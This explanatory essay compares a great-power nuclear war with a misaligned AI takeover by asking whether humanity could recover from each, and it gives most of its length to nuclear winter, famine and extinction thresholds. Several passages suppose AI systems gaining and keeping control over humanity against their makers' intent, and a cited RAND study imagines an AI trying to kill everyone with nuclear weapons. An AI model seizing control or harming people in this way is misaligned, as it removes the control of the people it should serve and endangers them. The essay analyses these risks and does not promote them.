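# Nuclear War and AI Takeover: Which Catastrophe Could Humanity Recover From?

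## What is being compared, and why does permanence matter?

Nuclear war and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the dangers that people who study catastrophic risk write about most. Many of them think civilization could recover from a nuclear war between great powers, but that humanity could not recover from a takeover by AI systems it had failed to control. This ranking does not depend on the number of deaths, because a war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors whose descendants rebuild, while a takeover could in principle leave most people alive but unable ever to regain control. To test the claim, we need to know what each event is, what it can lead to, and why a permanent loss should count for so much more than one that lasts for centuries.

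### Two events, several outcomes

In a great-power nuclear war, states such as the United States, Russia or China fire hundreds to thousands of nuclear warheads at one another. A smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, does not count.

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain and keep control over humanity's future. The systems need not be hostile. The main worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is that a far more capable system would harm people as a by-product, for example by consuming resources they need. Discussion of takeover usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

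Either event could end in more than one way. A great-power nuclear war would first bring mass death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reserve the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, and they assume that a full-scale nuclear war would do so. Civilizational collapse might follow, in which government and industrial food, water and power systems fail worldwide but some people survive. In a catastrophic setback, the survivors' technology falls to the level of at least 100 years earlier. Recovery means that survivors or their descendants regain roughly today's level of technology. Today's values and institutions may not return with it, so a rebuilt world could be rich and still be a tyranny. Lock-in occurs when such a tyranny, or any other state of affairs, becomes able to last indefinitely.

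An AI takeover could end in human extinction or in a permanent loss of control that people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent human disempowerment" for the second outcome, in which people may live in material comfort but have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it.

Loosely defined terms make it easy to compare these outcomes badly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who talk about AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Someone who counts collapse as doom when AI causes it, but as a survivable disaster when a war causes it, has decided the answer by applying a different standard to each.

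The usual standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare) and probability. A danger is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came about, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential," and that outcome is called an existential catastrophe. One of Bostrom's examples of an endurable horror is a Nazi-style Reich that rules for a decade, since humanity could eventually recover.

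Extinction alone is too narrow a test of existential catastrophe, and slightly the wrong one. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* accordingly includes "premature extinction" in its definition. Shulman and Thornley stress that a catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers from it, even if recovery takes many millennia.

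In 2002, Bostrom ranked sudden routes to human extinction roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause it, placing nuclear holocaust second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He ranked nuclear war that high mostly because of uncertainty. Scientists did not understand the climatic effects of a large war well, and people reduced to stone-age conditions might or might not prove hardier than other animal species. He also had a separate category, "crunches", for futures in which human life continues but never fulfils its potential, which would include survivors who never managed to rebuild.

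### Parfit's three outcomes

A well-known source of the argument that permanence matters so much is the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked whether the difference is larger between the first and second or between the second and third.

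Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. By headcount they would be right. In a population of 8 billion, the war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and extinction would kill the remaining 80 million. Parfit held that the second difference was "very much greater" because extinction would also end all the history that could have followed. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so if that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

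He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that all those later people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. For them, extinction would be so bad because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. The argument therefore works without adding up happiness, but it does depend on caring that a long and good future should happen, and many people do not accept that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. Shulman and Thornley argue that even if future generations do not matter, governments should do far more to prevent nuclear wars and AI disasters, because billions of living people might die. A reader who relies only on that argument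 has much less reason to rank the two catastrophes by permanence.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the surviving 1% recover, which he did not defend in those pages. Let V be the value of the whole future that peace would allow, and let r be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war go on to have that future. The expected value of the future is then rV after the 99% war and zero after extinction. Going from peace to the 99% war loses (1 − r)V, plus the deaths themselves, which are small beside V on Parfit's view. Going from the 99% war to extinction loses rV. At r = 99%, the second loss is about 99 times the first, which fits Parfit's ranking. At r = 50%, the two losses are about equal. At r = 10%, his ranking reverses and the 99% war has already done nine tenths of the damage, although the Earth's future is as long as before.

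The right value of r depends partly on food, fuel and population, and partly on politics. Parfit's second group wants a just world, and survivors would not have achieved that if they regained all twenty-first-century technology but lived under a regime that could never fall.

### Three factors

Comparing war with takeover takes three quantities. P is the probability that the event happens within some stated period, such as this century. The chance of permanence, u, is the probability that the event, once it has happened, proves to be an existential catastrophe. The last factor, f, is the share of the future's value that is lost if it does. Multiplied together they give the expected long-run loss:

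expected long-run loss = P × u × f

The factors u and f correspond to "permanently" and "drastically" in Bostrom's definition. For extinction, f is 1. A permanent dictatorship or a comfortable disempowerment might forfeit less than everything, which would put f below 1. Someone who thinks a locked-in future could be worse than no future would put f above 1.

Published estimates often combine P and u, and it helps to separate them. Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord gave about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an implied u of about 2%.

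Here is the formula at work on round numbers, which are invented and stand for nobody's estimate:

| Event | P | u | f | Expected long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power nuclear war | 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Misaligned AI takeover | 5% | 80% | 0.75 | 3% |

The war is twice as likely as the takeover, but its expected long-run loss is one sixth as large. Nearly all of that gap comes from u, the chance that the damage is permanent. If u were 30% for the war instead of 5%, the two expected losses would be equal.

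For war, u combines several routes to permanent damage. The survivors could die out or never rebuild, a victor could lock in its rule, or a rebuilt civilization could face the danger of advanced AI again and fare worse. Each route has its own probability and its own value of f, so u × f for war is a sum with one term for each route. A low chance of extinction therefore does not by itself make u low.

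The definition of takeover needs watching too. It includes the words "and keep it", which build a good deal of permanence in from the start. If people defeat a rogue system within a week, no takeover has occurred in this sense, and the episode lowers P instead of u. The definition of war has no such clause, since a war counts as a war whether or not anyone recovers from it. A high u for takeover is therefore partly bookkeeping, and it is fair only if the matching P leaves out every attempt that people would defeat or reverse. (A failed attempt might still do enormous damage on the way.)

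The formula leaves out any harm from which humanity fully recovers, so a war that killed 5 billion people would score zero if full recovery were certain. Bostrom warned that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor.

### Each event can help cause the other

Nuclear war and AI takeover are connected because the states most likely to fight a great-power war include the ones building the most advanced AI.

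Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI between the United States and China carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, and the winner may lose control of the AGI. They give several reasons why the race might lead to war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt them to hand launch decisions to machines. Inspectors cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. And a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may prefer to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that as preventive strikes on nuclear weapons become more feasible, every nuclear power has to treat its arsenal as less safe, keep it closer to hair-trigger alert, and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

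The strength of the link is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that anyone would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. Striking the rival's data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless, and it is hard to imagine either country doing that. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war, and to Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war and whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI makes people more likely to launch nuclear weapons, which does not require AI to launch any itself.

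War could also affect AI development. A war over Taiwan might cut the supply of chips and delay AGI by years. It might equally leave frightened governments running AI projects in secret and under time pressure, conditions that Rendall and colleagues expect to crowd out safety research. If a war makes a later takeover more likely, that added risk is one part of the war's u.

A policy can change both dangers in the same direction or reduce one while increasing the other. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated four strategies for their risks of loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. They rated a US national project to win the AI race high on loss of control, war and lock-in. A world in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage was rated "mid" on loss of control but still high on war. These ratings are the judgements of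 two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as a likely result of the present course. The comparison still matters in practice, because anyone who would accept a greater danger of war to slow AI down is relying on some view of how the two losses compare.

The comparison focuses on a great-power nuclear war in the years before AGI. Human leaders would fight it with arsenals much like today's, so what scientists know about soot, harvests and rebuilding applies directly. After AGI, present evidence would be a much poorer guide, because automated industry might speed up recovery enormously or new weapons might kill everyone. The period before AGI may be short. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few believe it has already arrived.

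### Is the comparison misleading?

Some scholars of nuclear weapons object to comparing the two dangers. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) replied in *Today's AI Threat*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is "misleadingly simple". They argued that the analogy belongs to the early Cold War, ignores what people later learned about nuclear danger, and risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. They thought a better comparison was nuclear winter, which would disrupt global systems in uncertain and complex cascades. They cited disinformation, polarization and synthetic media as examples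 of disruption already under way.

The objection is strong against any account that treats takeover as a sudden event, like a missile strike. Humans might lose control over years through many small transfers of authority, with no single day on which takeover clearly happened. Two forecasters who expected the same future could then give different values of P because they disagreed about what counts as takeover.

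This objection is weaker against a comparison of outcomes, because two catastrophes that differ completely in speed and mechanism can still be compared by whether anyone recovers from them. In any event, the case that humanity might never recover from a nuclear war rests largely on a slow chain of effects, from smoke to failed harvests to the breakdown of trade and government, and much less on the blasts.

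## How far would a nuclear war cool the climate and cut the food supply?

In a nuclear war, burning cities would send up soot. If enough of it rose above the weather, it would dim the sun and cool the climate for years, ruining harvests around the world. Scientists call this cooling nuclear winter, and they usually measure its severity in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, of soot. It matters for recovery because famine might kill many more people than the explosions, including people in neutral countries who could otherwise have helped to rebuild.

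Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, trace the idea to two studies from the early 1980s. In 1982, Crutzen and Birks suggested that attacks on cities would also set forests on fire and cover whole regions in dense but short-lived smoke. A year later, Turco and colleagues argued that the cities would burn too. Cities hold much more fuel than forests, so their fires could lift smoke into the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly 12 km up, where it could stay for years.

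The US Congress later asked for a new review of the science, and a National Academies committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report traces the chain of causes through six stages: the use of weapons, the fires, the rise and spread of smoke, the climate, ecosystems, and society. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The report is therefore mainly a guide to what scientists do not know, and it does not support claims that nuclear winter is certain or that it is a myth.

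The committee's overarching finding was that researchers have done too little modelling of nuclear war's effects and have not tested their models thoroughly enough. It also stressed that uncertainty accumulates from one stage to the next. The amount of soot that matters for the climate is a product of several numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that rises above the rain

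Suppose that scientists knew the first two numbers exactly but knew each of the other four only to within a factor of two. If all four errors pointed the same way, the answer could be wrong by a factor of up to 2⁴, or 16. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be about a factor of four. This doesn't include the uncertainty from modelling the climate, harvests or governments. According to the National Academies, the climate system is fairly well understood, and the largest gaps in knowledge concern the fires and human behaviour.

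### How many warheads, and on what targets?

The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it did when scientists first described nuclear winter. The total peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The 2025 paper *Extinction of the human species* gives a total of about 12,512, including 5,244 in the United States and 5,889 in Russia, though these counts are already a few years old. The decline does not rule out a nuclear winter, because there are still many more warheads than large cities. When the world total was about 14,000, Redfern and colleagues noted that it was enough to aim more than ten weapons at every city of over 100,000 people in the United States, Russia and China.

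The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for researchers to model: a large exchange between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400, a war between regional powers with 150, and a single detonation. The committee thought it more plausible that each side would fire about half its weapons than all of them, as some earlier studies had assumed, because a government would keep some to defend itself against other countries. It also expected military planners to choose more targets outside cities than inside them.

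The best-known climate study of a great-power war, *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019), makes very different assumptions. It models what it calls a near worst case, in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each strike urban areas. It lowers an earlier estimate of the soot from such a war from 180 Tg to 150 Tg to allow for more of it washing out in rain.

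Dividing 150 Tg by 4,400 warheads gives about 34,000 tonnes of soot per warhead. At that rate, the committee's 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg if they all hit cities, and about 27 Tg if only 40% did. The 40% is an invented figure, and the rate may be too low for a smaller war, because the densest cities might burn first. Even so, changing the war scenario can cut the soot estimate by more than four fifths while keeping the same assumptions about fires.

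Urban targets are also hard to separate from other targets. Redfern and colleagues point out that military bases and other strategic sites tend to hold a lot of fuel too. A strike on a military target such as a naval dockyard in the middle of a port city may also set the city on fire.

### Would the soot rise above the rain?

Below about 12 km, rain and snow remove soot within days or weeks. Above that height there is almost no rain, so soot can stay up for years. Soot can also rise higher because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises and carries the soot with it.

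Researchers have watched this happen with wildfire smoke. In 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia rose from about 12 km to above 20 km within a few weeks, according to Coupe and colleagues. The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 were larger, and *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) describes how the most carbon-rich part of the smoke climbed from 15 to 35 km as the sun heated it. Researchers still disagree about whether a burning city would push enough soot to the height where this can begin before rain removes it.

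Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, think most of the soot would not reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier researchers had assumed that such a war would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team instead simulated the fireball, the fire and the smoke, then fed the results into a climate model. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 km. No run produced a nuclear winter, and the climate effects were much smaller than in earlier work and statistically detectable for no more than five years.

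They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot put directly into the air between about 9 and 13 km, and the changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore roughly agree on how the climate would respond to soot at that height, and their estimates of the total soot from this war, 3.7 and 5 Tg, are fairly close. They disagree about how high the fires would carry the soot.

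*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the Los Alamos work with that of university and civilian researchers and attributes the difference in their results to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, and the heat drives the smoke up in a tall column. In a conflagration, the wind pushes a line of fire across the ground, and the smoke stays lower.

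The kind of fire depends heavily on how much fuel there is. The Los Alamos team based its fuel estimate on satellite images of a part of Atlanta around a country club. Redfern and colleagues report that this gave 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the target area and 0.91 across the whole simulation. Experience from the Second World War suggests that firestorms can form when fuel exceeds about 4 grams per square centimetre. Central Karachi or Mumbai may hold much more fuel than a leafy suburb of Atlanta.

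The Los Alamos simulation also used weather that favoured low smoke, with dry, stable air and a surface wind of 6 metres per second. Redfern and colleagues tested how such conditions affect smoke height in sixteen simulations of fires 2 or 4 km in radius that burned for 90 minutes. Moisture did the most to lift the smoke, while faster wind and more stable air kept it lower. However, their model did not simulate rain washing smoke out of the air, which moisture could also cause. It also left out the sun's heating of the soot, which would have lifted some of the smoke higher.

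*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), from a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, modelled the same 100-warhead war with different amounts of fuel. When 1 gram per square centimetre burned, the soot was soon removed from the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. When 16 grams burned, in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface, by 1 to 1.5°C according to ZME Science. The 16-gram case is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes flat ground, evenly spread fuel, and a fire after every detonation that is more like Hiroshima's firestorm than Nagasaki's weaker fire.

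| Fuel (g per cm²) | Where the figure comes from | What happened to the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Reisner and colleagues, whole simulated area | Nearly all soot stayed below 12 km |
| 1 | Wagman and colleagues, low case | Soot soon left the air, with no global effect |
| 1.3 | Redfern and colleagues, heavy logging debris | Height varied with moisture and wind |
| 2.6 | An earlier simulation of the wartime Hamburg fire | Hamburg had a firestorm |
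| 4 | Rule of thumb from wartime bombing | Firestorms can form above this level |
| 16 | Wagman and colleagues, high case | Soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface |

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on where modern cities fall between about 1 and 16 grams, and nobody has measured this well. The National Academies found that scientists know far more about the fuel in forests than in urban, suburban and industrial areas, and that the amount in built-up areas varies widely around the world. Wartime fires may also be poor guides, because builders now use different materials. The supposed minimum amount of fuel for a firestorm is only a rough guide, since Hamburg had a firestorm even though the simulation of it used less fuel than that.

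Differences in fuel load may not fully explain the different results. In a 2019 reply to critics, the Los Alamos team tried a much heavier load, about 73 grams per square centimetre, and still found little soot at great heights. Critics respond that the fire simulation in the team's original study covered only about 40 minutes, which may be too short to capture the full rise of the smoke.

Both laboratory studies also model a much smaller war than the one that matters most here. A hundred 15-kiloton weapons have a total yield of 1.5 megatons, while the American-Russian war in Coupe and colleagues' study has a yield of 440 megatons, nearly 300 times as much. Larger warheads also light larger fires. Redfern and colleagues used a fire radius of 2 km for a 15-kiloton weapon and 4 km for a 100-kiloton one, which is four times the area, and the National Academies list a fire's area among the factors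 that determine how high its smoke rises. The Los Alamos result is good evidence that 5 Tg is too high for an attack on lightly built districts in dry weather, but much weaker evidence that thousands of larger fires in the middle of cities would have no serious effect. A severe nuclear winter after a great-power war remains a real possibility, though the evidence on fires does not show that it is the most likely result.

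### Are the scientists biased?

Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that this split reflects the laboratories' interest in playing down the climate effects. The laboratories gain money and influence from a policy that keeps a first strike possible, but even a successful first strike would be suicidal if its smoke also starved the country that launched it. Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not work with the civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' studies from conferences and journals.

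The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike irrational and the Livermore physicist Edward Teller called him a propagandist. Teller said there were too many uncertainties to know whether a war would cool the climate, though he did not directly deny that it might. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion forty years later.

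Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists can be sound and that neither side has been politically neutral. The studies give further reasons not to judge them by their authors' employers. Livermore is a weapons laboratory, yet its scientists published a case in which 100 small warheads cool the planet. The Los Alamos team published the test in which its model reproduced the earlier results. On the other side, Coupe and colleagues end their paper with a call for eventual nuclear disarmament. Motives are a good reason to check a study's assumptions, but better measurements of the fuel in cities would do much more to settle the argument.

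There is also a dispute over who should make those measurements. The National Academies recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, coordinate research on urban fuel. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, objects that secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the results. That is a real danger, although the National Academies also recommended funding both independent researchers and national laboratories.

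An international study may be more widely trusted. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ross describes the panel's study as the UN's first on the environmental effects since 1988. Schiff reports that Russia, France and Britain voted against creating the panel, China voted for it, and the other nuclear-armed states abstained. The panel has 21 members, including four from the United States, two from Britain and one from China, but none from Russia. Its report is due at the end of 2027.

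### How cold, and for how long?

If 150 Tg of soot did reach the upper atmosphere, global average temperature would fall by up to about 9°C, according to a climate simulation by Coupe and colleagues. They added the soot over one week in May, at heights of roughly 9 to 13 km above the United States and Russia. In the simulation, winds spread it over most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and carried some into the Southern Hemisphere within two. Only 30 to 40% of normal sunlight reached the ground for the first six months.

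Land far from the sea cooled the most. Continental North America and Eurasia were at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers, and average summer temperatures were below freezing as far south as northern Texas. In Iowa, the daily minimum rose above freezing only once in the first two years. The growing season (the longest run of frost-free days) fell below 50 days across much of the American interior and below 25 in all of Russia. Global rainfall dropped by as much as 58%, and the Asian summer monsoon did not return for at least seven years.

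An older NASA model gave similar cooling from the same war, which makes the simulated cooling more credible. But both simulations started with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so their agreement isn't evidence that fires would lift it there. The new simulation also treated the soot as pure black carbon, while real smoke would contain other carbon compounds that might make it fall sooner.

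The longer soot stays in the atmosphere, the more harvests fail. Scientists usually measure this with an e-folding time, the time it takes for the amount of soot to drop to about 37% of its starting level. Coupe and colleagues found an e-folding time of 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 in the older model, which didn't account for particles sticking together, growing and falling faster. Less than 2 Tg remained after ten years in their simulation, compared with the 9 Tg or so that a steady decline at the 3.5-year rate would leave, because the growing particles fell faster after the second year. Temperatures recovered more slowly than the soot cleared because the oceans had lost heat and sea ice had spread. Fifteen years after the war, the world was still 0.5 to 1°C colder than before.

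Estimates for smaller wars vary similarly. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014) estimated an e-folding time of 8.7 years for 5 Tg of soot, although their model did not let the particles grow. In the Livermore study, the effect on sunlight lasted about 4 years in total, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

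Less soot would mean less cooling, but the cooling would not fall in proportion to the soot. The National Academies note that the dimming may level off once the smoke is thick enough, because the first layers already block much of the light. If 150 Tg of soot lets through 35% of sunlight and acts as a simple, even filter, then a fraction x of that amount lets through roughly 0.35 to the power x. For the 68 Tg worked out above, x is 0.45 and about 62% of the light gets through. For 27 Tg, about 83% does. So 68 Tg blocks almost 60% as much light as 150 Tg, with less than half the soot. A war with 2,000 warheads could still be a disaster for farming if the fires behaved as the university researchers expect.

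### From cold to famine

Besides the cold, crops would face less light, less rain and a shorter growing season. The National Academies expect the worst effects on farming in temperate regions north of 30°N, which include most of the United States, Europe and northern China. Plants might grow more in some dry regions, because cooler soil loses less water. Confidence in these projections is low because most research on crops and climate deals with slow warming, and few models can handle sudden cold.

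Increased ultraviolet light could add to the damage, because soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone there. Mills and colleagues calculated ozone losses of 20 to 50% over populated areas after a war that produced 5 Tg of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of 5 and 150 Tg, so it assumes the soot amounts that the laboratories dispute.

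The most widely quoted estimate of deaths comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. For six wars that produce between 5 and 150 Tg of soot, they simulated the loss of major crops and wild-caught sea fish, estimated the changes in livestock, and calculated how many calories would be left for people to eat. They concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Shulman and Thornley use the same figure of 5 billion deaths to define a global catastrophe.

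Each death total is calculated for a particular amount of soot. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives a ninefold range for a war between India and Pakistan, from 5 to 47 Tg, depending on how many warheads the two sides use and how many cities they destroy. The total of 5 billion deaths is for the 150 Tg case, in which thousands of warheads hit cities. If a war used half as many weapons, or if much of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, we should expect fewer deaths from cold and darkness.

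Food would run short even if the sky stayed clear. Countries under attack would lose most of their industry, and farms elsewhere would lose imported fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Climate studies alone do not include these losses, so a full estimate of hunger after a war would have to add them to the losses from the changed climate.

### What could adaptation change?

Xia and colleagues' totals also depend on how people respond. They assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that countries would adapt only to a limited extent. They tested some changes and found that wasting less food would help only a little. Other researchers modelled the same loss of sunlight but assumed that trade would continue and that countries would adapt quickly and on a large scale. They concluded that many, possibly all, of the famine deaths could be avoided, a difference of billions of lives.

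Neither assumption looks safe. Trade would probably not stop everywhere, because countries with food to sell would still need fuel, medicines and spare parts. But a war between great powers would destroy ports, ships and banks, and frightened governments might ban food exports when other countries needed them most. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* warns that governments can choose policies that make matters worse, and points to the disruption caused by COVID-19, which destroyed no ports or power stations.

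Stored food would delay shortages. If the world held four months' supply, for illustration, the reserves would fill the gap for eight months if harvests fell by half, and for less than four and a half if they fell by 90%. Either way, the reserves would run out years before the sky cleared in a 150 Tg winter. Farmers could stretch them by slaughtering animals early and giving people the grain the animals would have eaten.

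After that, people would need to turn to what researchers call "resilient foods", which could still be produced in large amounts with little sunlight. Candidates include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could make up a balanced diet after 150 Tg of soot, and treats the survival of industry and trade as a major uncertainty. Seaweed needs ropes and boats, while sugar and bacterial protein need working factories, and the countries with the most factories are also likely to be targets.

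Other options need less industry. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for the best mix of hardy crops for New Zealand if it lost all trade, including with Australia. The study covers several levels of soot, as well as a war that causes no nuclear winter. It leaves out food awaiting export, mostly milk powder and other dairy products, because that supply would soon run out. New Zealand normally exports food and is far from any likely target, so it would find it much easier to feed itself than a crowded country that depends on imported grain.

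Speed would matter as much as technology. Farmers would need seed for hardier crops before the next planting season, and factories would need to be converted before food stores ran out. The ANFOSa project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria is modelling food shortages after a nuclear war. Better estimates would help governments plan, but a plan made after the war began might come too late for the first failed harvest.

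## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

A famine that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion alive. To end the species, a nuclear war would have to kill nearly all of them too, including farmers, fishers and herders in countries that nobody had attacked.

Blast alone could not kill everyone. A 1-megaton warhead knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. If all of the world's 12,500 or so warheads were that powerful (the average is probably closer to a tenth of that) and no two blasts overlapped, the destruction would cover about 1.9 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the Earth's land.

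Fallout would reach further. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2020) starts from an older estimate that 10,000 megatons of explosions would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian weapons now total about 2,500 megatons, which would cover 7.5% if the area shrinks in proportion. That could still include the homes of billions, because 95% of the world's people live on 10% of its land. But most of the Southern Hemisphere would escape. Fallout is also most dangerous in the first days and weeks, so people who could shelter for that long might survive even in badly contaminated places.

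Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors might also melt down if their backup generators failed. Rodriguez points out that Australia has only one reactor, and that the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area about 2% the size of Australia.

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after asking whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so with every nuclear weapon on Earth. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

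### Three levels of destruction

The remaining danger is that the war's survivors die out from hunger, cold, disease or fighting. Rodriguez asks how likely that is within about a generation for each of three catastrophes of increasing severity. She leaves aside whether the survivors would ever rebuild.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
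| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

(One sentence in her discussion of the third case calls extinction "fairly likely", but this looks like a slip, since it contradicts her summary and her closing judgement.)

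The second case most resembles a great-power nuclear war, though it is worse than the most widely quoted famine estimate. Rodriguez expects many of the 800 million to starve or die in fights over food, leaving between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions alive. At first, the survivors would live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. She calls this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Even if the war destroyed 55% of supplies, she thinks the rest would last between one year and ten or more, depending largely on how many people survived. In that time they would have to learn to farm or fish in a colder climate.

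City dwellers might fail at this. Rodriguez discusses several groups of fit, well-equipped European explorers, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, who died in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers did not know how to find and prepare the local food. But survivors of a war would have libraries, knives, matches and fishing rods, and Rodriguez found that a popular survival manual contained nearly all the knowledge the explorers had lacked. Between 1 and 2 billion people also already live by small-scale farming.

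The grace period could be shorter than Rodriguez suggests. Her figures assume that people eat food before it spoils. One reader pointed out that the world's food stocks are much smaller just before the northern harvest than at the end of the year, so the length of the grace period would depend partly on the month the war began. Another objected that petrol goes bad in three to six months, whereas she had assumed about five years. Rodriguez calls the supply estimates very rough and says she spent only an hour or two on some of her questions, so her conclusions are informed guesses.

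Her case for survival depends more on how few people the species needs. She estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to continue is between 100 and 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This shows that a small founding population need not die out from inbreeding, but it is weaker evidence that one could survive droughts and epidemics, because those 350 people lived in a society with many other farmers and traders.

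Rodriguez allows for such shocks by setting the danger point well above 1,000 survivors. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 survivors (99.999% of people killed) and 8,000 (99.9999% killed). A ruined climate would raise the danger point, but 3 billion survivors would still be nearly 40,000 times as many as 80,000.

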